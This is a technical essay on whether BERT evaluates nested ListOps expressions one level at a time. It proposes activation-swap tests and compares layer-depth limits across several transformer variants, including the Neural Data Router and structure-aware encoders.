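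A shortcut would normally give 4 in all three cases, because it doesn't use a result at the MIN token. "Take the largest digit" and "ignore the inner brackets" are already ruled out, since they give 9 and 3 for the original list. But other rules can give the right answer by accident. For example, the median of all five digits is correct for the original list, where it is 4, and for the first two donors. The swap could expose such a rule even when the model answers these lists correctly.

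BERT could also place its marks on the digits, in which case swapping the MIN token would have no effect. To test this, researchers could replace the state of the 4 with the state of the 4 from `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 1] 3]`, which has the same position but isn't the smallest digit in its sub-list. If BERT relies on a mark at the 4, it should lose the sub-list's contribution and answer 3. That would still be staged evaluation, with a mark in place of a stored value. If the answer stayed 4 no matter which layer the swap was made in, BERT probably wouldn't be using any mark on the digit.

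The pattern 6, 4, 6 could also arise if the MIN token held the digits of its sub-list without having compared them, and a higher layer found the minimum later. Swapping the whole state can't rule this out, because it moves the donor's digits and operator together. To separate them, researchers could first look for a few directions that seem to hold the value, as Wu and colleagues did for digits. They would then swap only these directions, using the operator token of `[MAX 2 [LAST 1 9 6] 3]` as the donor. If the directions hold the value, BERT should answer 6. If they hold the digits 1, 9 and 6 and the original MIN stays in place, the minimum is 1 and BERT should answer 3.

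The test should cover every layer. Swapping the MIN token's vector before layer 1 can't change anything, because the vector is the same in the original list and in the donors in the table. Swapping it after layer 12 can't change anything either if the classifier reads only [CLS]. Any effect has to appear and disappear between these points. It should appear once the value has reached the MIN token, and disappear once the value has passed to other tokens. Based on the published maps, layers 6 to 10 seem a good place to start.

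A negative result would need a further check, because BERT may keep the value at the closing bracket or spread it over several tokens. Researchers could swap all the sub-list's tokens at once. In the early layers, this swap should change the answer to 6 whatever method BERT uses, as long as the method depends on the sub-list. Researchers could then leave one token at a time out of the swap to find which ones matter.

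Deeper lists would test the order of the steps. `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 6 [MAX 1 5]] 3]` evaluates to 5, and replacing the 5 with a 4 changes the answer to 4. If BERT evaluates the list in stages, swapping the inner MAX token should work in lower layers than swapping the MIN token around it. A running computation could produce the same order, so researchers would also need to compare an early and a late sub-list of equal depth.

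One list proves little, but a short program could generate thousands of such pairs. None of these tests requires retraining BERT. Researchers should report how often BERT gives the predicted answer and how much its score for 6 changes relative to its score for 4. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend including a continuous measure like this because a swap can have an effect too small to change the answer.

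## Could a twelve-layer encoder evaluate deeply nested lists one level at a time?

A twelve-layer network could evaluate nested lists one level at a time, but only to a limited depth. If BERT's layers have the roles that Ballout and colleagues give them, the limit is between three and five levels. Many of the lists it was fine-tuned on may be deeper than that. If so, BERT would have to handle several levels in one layer or use another method.

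### Counting the layers

According to Ballout and colleagues, layer 6 identifies the sub-lists, and by layer 10 only the simplified list is left, with the root operator still to apply. All the inner reductions would therefore have to happen in layers 7 to 10. If each level takes s layers, the greatest nesting depth that fits is

$$D=1+\left\lfloor\frac{10-6}{s}\right\rfloor$$

where the 1 stands for the root operator. One layer per level gives a depth of 5, and two layers per level give a depth of 3.

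In principle, one layer could evaluate one level, with attention collecting the digits and the feed-forward network picking one of them. But the network that Csordás and colleagues built for such tasks took two steps per operator on ListOps. First the elements attended to their operator, and then the network wrote the result at the operator's position. In BERT, layer 6 might already perform the first step, since digits attend to their operators there. That wouldn't raise the limit, because the first two reductions would finish in layers 7 and 9 and the third only in layer 11.

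Ballout and colleagues don't report how deep their lists are, and the length of 200 to 400 tokens doesn't settle it. Suppose every list has five elements, two of them sub-lists except at the innermost level. Counting an opening bracket and its operator as one token, the number of tokens at depth d is

$$N_d=2N_{d-1}+5,\qquad N_1=7$$

which gives 187 tokens at a depth of 5 and 379 at a depth of 6. With the ten-element lists assumed earlier, a depth of 4 already takes 441 tokens. A lopsided list, with a single sub-list at each level, could be far deeper than either.

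A list of depth 6 has five inner levels, too many for four layers to evaluate at one level per layer. BERT would have to handle two levels in the same layer, for instance by merging a MAX with the MAX that contains it, or discard elements from the outside in.

The weak point of this arithmetic is that the layer roles come from a handful of short lists, which seem to have only one inner level. BERT has no need to hurry on such lists. On deeper ones it might start reducing in layer 3 or 4, since the digits of an innermost sub-list are next to each other and the lower layers attend to neighbours anyway. Csordás and colleagues used a rule of thumb for choosing the size of their networks:

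$$\text{layers}=\text{depth}\times\text{steps per operation}+\text{a few more}$$

If two of the twelve layers are used to get an overview of the input and read out the result, ten remain for evaluating the list. Those ten are enough for a depth of 5 if each operation takes two steps, or a depth of 10 if each takes one.

Networks can also give correct answers with fewer layers than the rule requires. Csordás and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, in which the network applies a chain of functions to a symbol. The functions are fixed tables that the network has to learn. They trained versions of their network with different numbers of layers on chains of up to five functions, and tested them on chains of nine or ten as well. These are the results with the functions written in the order in which they apply:

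| Layers | Up to 5 functions | 9 or 10 functions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 14% |
| 6 | 100% | 22% |
| 8 | 100% | 23% |
| 10 | 100% | 75% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

The longest training chains have more functions than the four-layer network has layers, so the network must have combined some of the steps. This worked on familiar chains but failed almost completely on longer ones.

The ordinary transformer in their ListOps experiments had six layers, yet it got 74% of the lists right at depths of 7 and 8. Evaluating those lists in stages would take at least seven layers, even at one layer per level. So BERT's high accuracy on modified ListOps doesn't prove that the lists in that dataset are shallow enough for staged evaluation.

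### What the average depth of 9.6 counts

Nangia and Bowman report an average tree depth of 9.6, but this is an average over tokens, in trees that also count the steps within each list. It therefore doesn't show that staged evaluation would take nearly all of BERT's twelve layers at one layer per level.

The tree builds a list by adding one element at a time. For `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0]`, it first joins the MAX and the 2, then adds the 9, the finished MIN list, the 0 and the closing bracket:

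```
(((((  [MAX 2 )  9 )  MIN list )  0 )  ] )
```

The last bracket is one step below the top of the tree, the 0 is two steps down, and the outer 2 is five steps down. The 4 is six steps down, although only two operators apply to it. The nine tokens average 4.2 steps, in a list with a nesting depth of 2. A list of 16 digits with no nesting would average 9.4.

The k-th of n elements is n − k + 2 steps below the top of its own list, so the average in a four-element list is 3.5 steps. If all lists had four elements, an average of 9.6 would correspond to a digit inside about three nested lists. Some lists are much deeper, since the program that generates them allows up to 20 levels.

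A transformer doesn't need the steps within a list, because attention can collect all the elements at once. Only the nesting uses up layers.

### What theory allows

A method that needs at least one layer per level can evaluate at most twelve levels in a twelve-layer network. The network might still solve a list of depth 13 by using a method that doesn't need a layer for every level.

Nandakumar and colleagues worked out how many layers are enough for a related problem, predicting the next word of a string from an artificial grammar. For a grammar with d levels, they constructed a transformer with d blocks, each with attention and a feed-forward network. In each block, attention gathers the symbols that belong to the same group, and the feed-forward network uses a memorised table of rules to output the symbol one level higher. Another 5d + 7 feed-forward layers without attention then determine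 which words can come next. A network that only had to evaluate a list would not need these extra layers.

Twelve blocks can therefore handle twelve levels, if someone sets the parameters by hand. An earlier construction for encoders such as BERT, which Nandakumar and colleagues cite, needs more layers as the sentence gets longer, and far more than twelve for a list of 200 tokens. The newer construction needs only one block per level, but it covers a narrower class of grammars. Neither construction shows the minimum number of layers needed.

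The construction also wouldn't fit into BERT-base. The construction's attention depends only on token positions, so it needs a separate head for every possible tree shape. A list of ten elements, each either a digit or a flat sub-list of ten digits, has only two levels but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible shapes, and BERT-base has 12 heads per layer. BERT can avoid this problem because its attention responds to content, which lets it find the brackets in each list.

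### A network that waits for its inputs

Csordás and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformer lacks several things it would need to learn staged evaluation, so they changed the design and called the resulting network the Neural Data Router.

All layers of the Neural Data Router share the same parameters, so any operation it learns is available at every step. Each BERT layer has its own parameters, so if BERT learns to find a minimum in layer 7, it has to learn this again in layer 8 before it can reduce a MIN list there.

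The second change is a copy gate, which lets a token pass through a layer unchanged. If h is the token's current state and u is the new state that the layer proposes, the next state is

$$h'=g\odot u+(1-g)\odot h$$

where each number in g lies between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. When g is 0, the token keeps its old state. The network computes g after attention, so whether a token changes can depend on whether its inputs are ready. At the start of training the gates are about 95% closed. BERT has nothing equivalent. Its layers can make a change small, but it has no switch for skipping one.

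The last change makes attention prefer the nearest match. The network first calculates a probability P_ij that token j is what token i is looking for, and then sets the attention weight to

$$A_{ij}=P_{ij}\prod_{k\ \text{closer to}\ i}\left(1-P_{ik}\right)$$

If two operators each match with probability 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Ordinary attention would give two equally good matches the same weight.

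On the deeper ListOps lists, the full network scored 99%, while a version with the copy gate but without the preference for the nearest match scored 90%. The Neural Data Router's advantage over an ordinary transformer was larger on nested additions and multiplications modulo 10, such as `((4*7)+2)`, which equals 0. It scored 98% on the deeper expressions, and the ordinary transformer scored 47%. The advantage was likely larger because a network can rarely ignore a branch in arithmetic, but often can with MAX and MIN.

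Csordás and colleagues also followed the computation on single lists, including this one with a nesting depth of 4:

```
[SUM
    [MED
        [MIN 1 7 4 [MAX 2 4 0 8 9]]    (MAX comes to 9, MIN to 1)
        7
    ]                                  (comes to 4)
    5
    [MED 8 5 8]                        (comes to 8)
    0 7
]
```

One head linked elements to their operators, but only once the elements were ready. At first the 1, the 7 and the 4 attended to MIN. The MAX list also attended to MIN at step 3, after the network had copied the 9 to the position of MAX. The 7 that follows the MIN list later attended to the first MED, although MAX is the nearest operator to its left. Attention to the nearest operator can't explain this link, though it can explain most of those in BERT's published maps. The attention hardly changed after eight or nine steps, which is consistent with two steps for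 each of the four levels.

The MAX list contains a 9 and the MIN list a 1, so the value of the MIN list can be found without evaluating MAX. The network still evaluated MAX first, so it seems to have worked through the operations mechanically.

This interpretation also relies on attention maps, and Csordás and colleagues did not intervene on the network to confirm it. But it has better support than the interpretation of BERT's maps, because the gates control whether a token's state changes, and they opened for the deepest operations first, then for the outer ones. The network also solved lists deeper than any in its training. Csordás and colleagues saw parts of the same attention pattern in an ordinary transformer with relative positions, which scored 79% on the deeper lists. So a network can show a partly readable pattern even when its method is unreliable on lists deeper than those it was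 trained on.

### A network that can only reduce

The tiny transformer by Ito and colleagues builds more of the method into the network. It repeats one layer, reducing the deepest sub-expressions on each pass, and stops by itself when no brackets remain. In the list above, it would reduce MAX on the first pass and leave `[MED 8 5 8]` until the third, whereas the Neural Data Router started on both at once. Both orders take one round per level of nesting.

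The network for ListOps has 4,416 parameters. Ito and colleagues trained it from random starting values on lists of depth 1 and 2, and nine of ten training runs succeeded. The trained networks made no errors on 100 lists at each depth from 3 to 30. The longest list had more than 41,000 tokens.

To find out whether repeating a layer is enough, they also trained in the same way ordinary transformers that repeat a layer, using three methods of representing position. For each method, only one run in five learned the training depths. On ListOps, these successful runs scored 97% to 100% at depth 2, between 37% and 43% at depth 3, and about chance at depth 10.

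The network's success depends on what Ito and colleagues built into it. It counts brackets by design, and its attention can't cross the boundaries of the sub-expression being reduced. Lists have at most three elements. The network also adds up the tokens of a sub-expression regardless of their order, so it couldn't compute FIRST or LAST without further changes.

BERT has not been shown to solve lists deeper than its training lists or to apply the same operation at each level, as these two networks do. Its tests on longer lists didn't separate length from depth. The two networks' designs also make it possible to tell at which step a token changes.

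### Writing down every value

A network can also get around the limit on layers by writing down intermediate results and reading them again. *The Confidence Shortcut* tests this with masked diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill in its positions in any order. Its ListOps model is an eight-layer transformer that, like BERT, uses attention in both directions. The model has to output the value of every operation, so the correct output for SUM(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8)) is 2 7 3 0. This format follows later work from 2024 by Ballout and others, who added intermediate results to the answers that models learn to give.

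The model fills one position at a time, then runs all eight layers again on an input that includes the values it has written so far. If it has already written the values of the inner operations, each new value requires only one more operation, and eight layers should be more than enough for that however deeply the list is nested.

The study compares two rules for the order in which the model fills in values: it either fills the position it is most confident about at each step, or must complete all the operations on one level before starting the next, from the inside out. It also compares three ways of training on 200,000 expressions with depths of 1 to 5. The first hides values at random. The second does the same but gives more weight to values to which the model already assigns high probability. The third trains on partly filled answers, with values filled in the order set by the model's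 own confidence. An answer counts as correct only if every value is right.

| Training | Order of filling | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | Depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hiding | Most confident first | 99.6% | 33.0% | 1.3% |
| Random hiding | Inner levels first | 99.6% | 33.0% | 1.7% |
| More weight on likely values | Most confident first | 46.6% | 23.0% | 3.3% |
| More weight on likely values | Inner levels first | 47.8% | 19.3% | 3.3% |
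| Confidence order | Most confident first | 83.0% | 20.3% | 1.0% |
| Confidence order | Inner levels first | 78.2% | 18.3% | 0.0% |

Filling the inner levels first gave no consistent advantage, even on the deeper lists. The training method mattered much more, at least up to a depth of 6.

The drop at depth 6 may exaggerate the model's difficulty, because one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. If an expression has 15 operations and the model gets each one right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all of them right only about a third of the time. Still, the model was nearly perfect at depth 5, and a shortage of layers can't explain why it failed at depth 6. It may have had trouble finding the right inner values among those it had written, since the output lists them without their operators. BERT could fail on deep lists for similar reasons long before it ran out of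 layers.

### Attention restricted to the tree

He, Flicke and colleagues (2024), in *HDT*, compared BERT's design with an encoder that receives the structure of its input. They used ListOps with two to five elements per list and up to 20 levels of nesting, leaving out the rare lists too long for BERT. All the networks had 12 layers and used vectors of only 128 numbers, so the "BERT" here is much smaller than the pretrained BERT-base.

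In the structure-aware encoder, a token can attend only to its own operator, to the other elements of its list and, if it is an operator, to its elements. He and colleagues then removed some of these links:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT design, attention to all tokens | 75.9% |
| Attention along the tree | 79.7% |
| The same, but elements can't attend to their operator | 85.6% |
| The same, and elements can't attend to each other either | 86.2% |

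The BERT design did about as well as Nangia and Bowman's best left-to-right network. It was less accurate on long lists, while the structure-aware encoder's accuracy was stable across lengths.

In the most restricted version, operators receive information from their elements but send none back. Information can then rise only one level per layer, so after 12 layers the root operator has received nothing from more than 12 levels below it. This encoder comes close to a network that must evaluate one level at a time, although it could also pass on several digits of a sub-list and leave the comparison to a higher layer. It reached 86.2% accuracy, so twelve layers of this width can do about ten points better than BERT's design does. The encoder gained the extra accuracy from being given the tree, which BERT has to work out from the brackets.

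In BERT's layer 6, the links that stand out are those where digits attend to their operators, which are the links He and colleagues removed first. Such a link can mark which operation a digit belongs to, but it doesn't carry the digit to the operator. A network that finds the brackets itself may need these links as a preparatory step, which would explain why the Neural Data Router took two steps per level. The reduction itself requires collecting the digits, and the published maps of layer 6 don't show where that happens.

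### Accuracy against nesting depth

If BERT evaluates lists one level at a time, its accuracy should stay high until the nesting is too deep for its number of layers, then fall. Ballout and colleagues could make a first plot of accuracy against nesting depth from their 2,000 test lists, using only lists of similar length. If the layers have their published roles, accuracy should fall after a depth of 3 or 5. If BERT can use nearly all its layers for reductions, the fall could come as late as 10.

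A drop in accuracy with depth would not confirm the account, because it also occurs in networks that can't run out of steps. In the experiments by Pert and colleagues, an LSTM, which takes one step per token, fell from 65.9% to 44.9% on average when the maximum depth rose from 3, as in training, to 5. Their own network, which repeatedly combines neighbouring pairs and so takes nine rounds for a list of 400 tokens, fell from 74.7% to 45.9%. BERT's training lists should therefore include plenty of examples at every depth in the test. Otherwise, accuracy might fall only because some depths were unfamiliar.

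A more informative test would be to remove the top two or four layers of BERT, fine-tune each shortened version on the same lists and compare how accuracy changes with nesting depth. If BERT evaluates one level every two layers, removing two layers should make accuracy start falling at a nesting depth one level shallower and barely change it on shallow lists. If accuracy instead dropped by a similar amount at all depths, or hardly at all, the number of layers would not be what limits the depth BERT can handle.

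It would also help to include lists that are deep but easy, such as `[FIRST 2 [MAX 3 [MIN 8 [MAX 1 5] 7] 4] 6]`. This list is nested four levels deep, but its answer is the 2 right after FIRST. A network that finishes every inner list before applying the root operator needs enough layers for all four levels, and should fail on such lists once they are too deep. If BERT answered them correctly at any depth but failed on equally deep lists whose answer comes from the innermost sub-list, it would have to be skipping the reductions it doesn't need.
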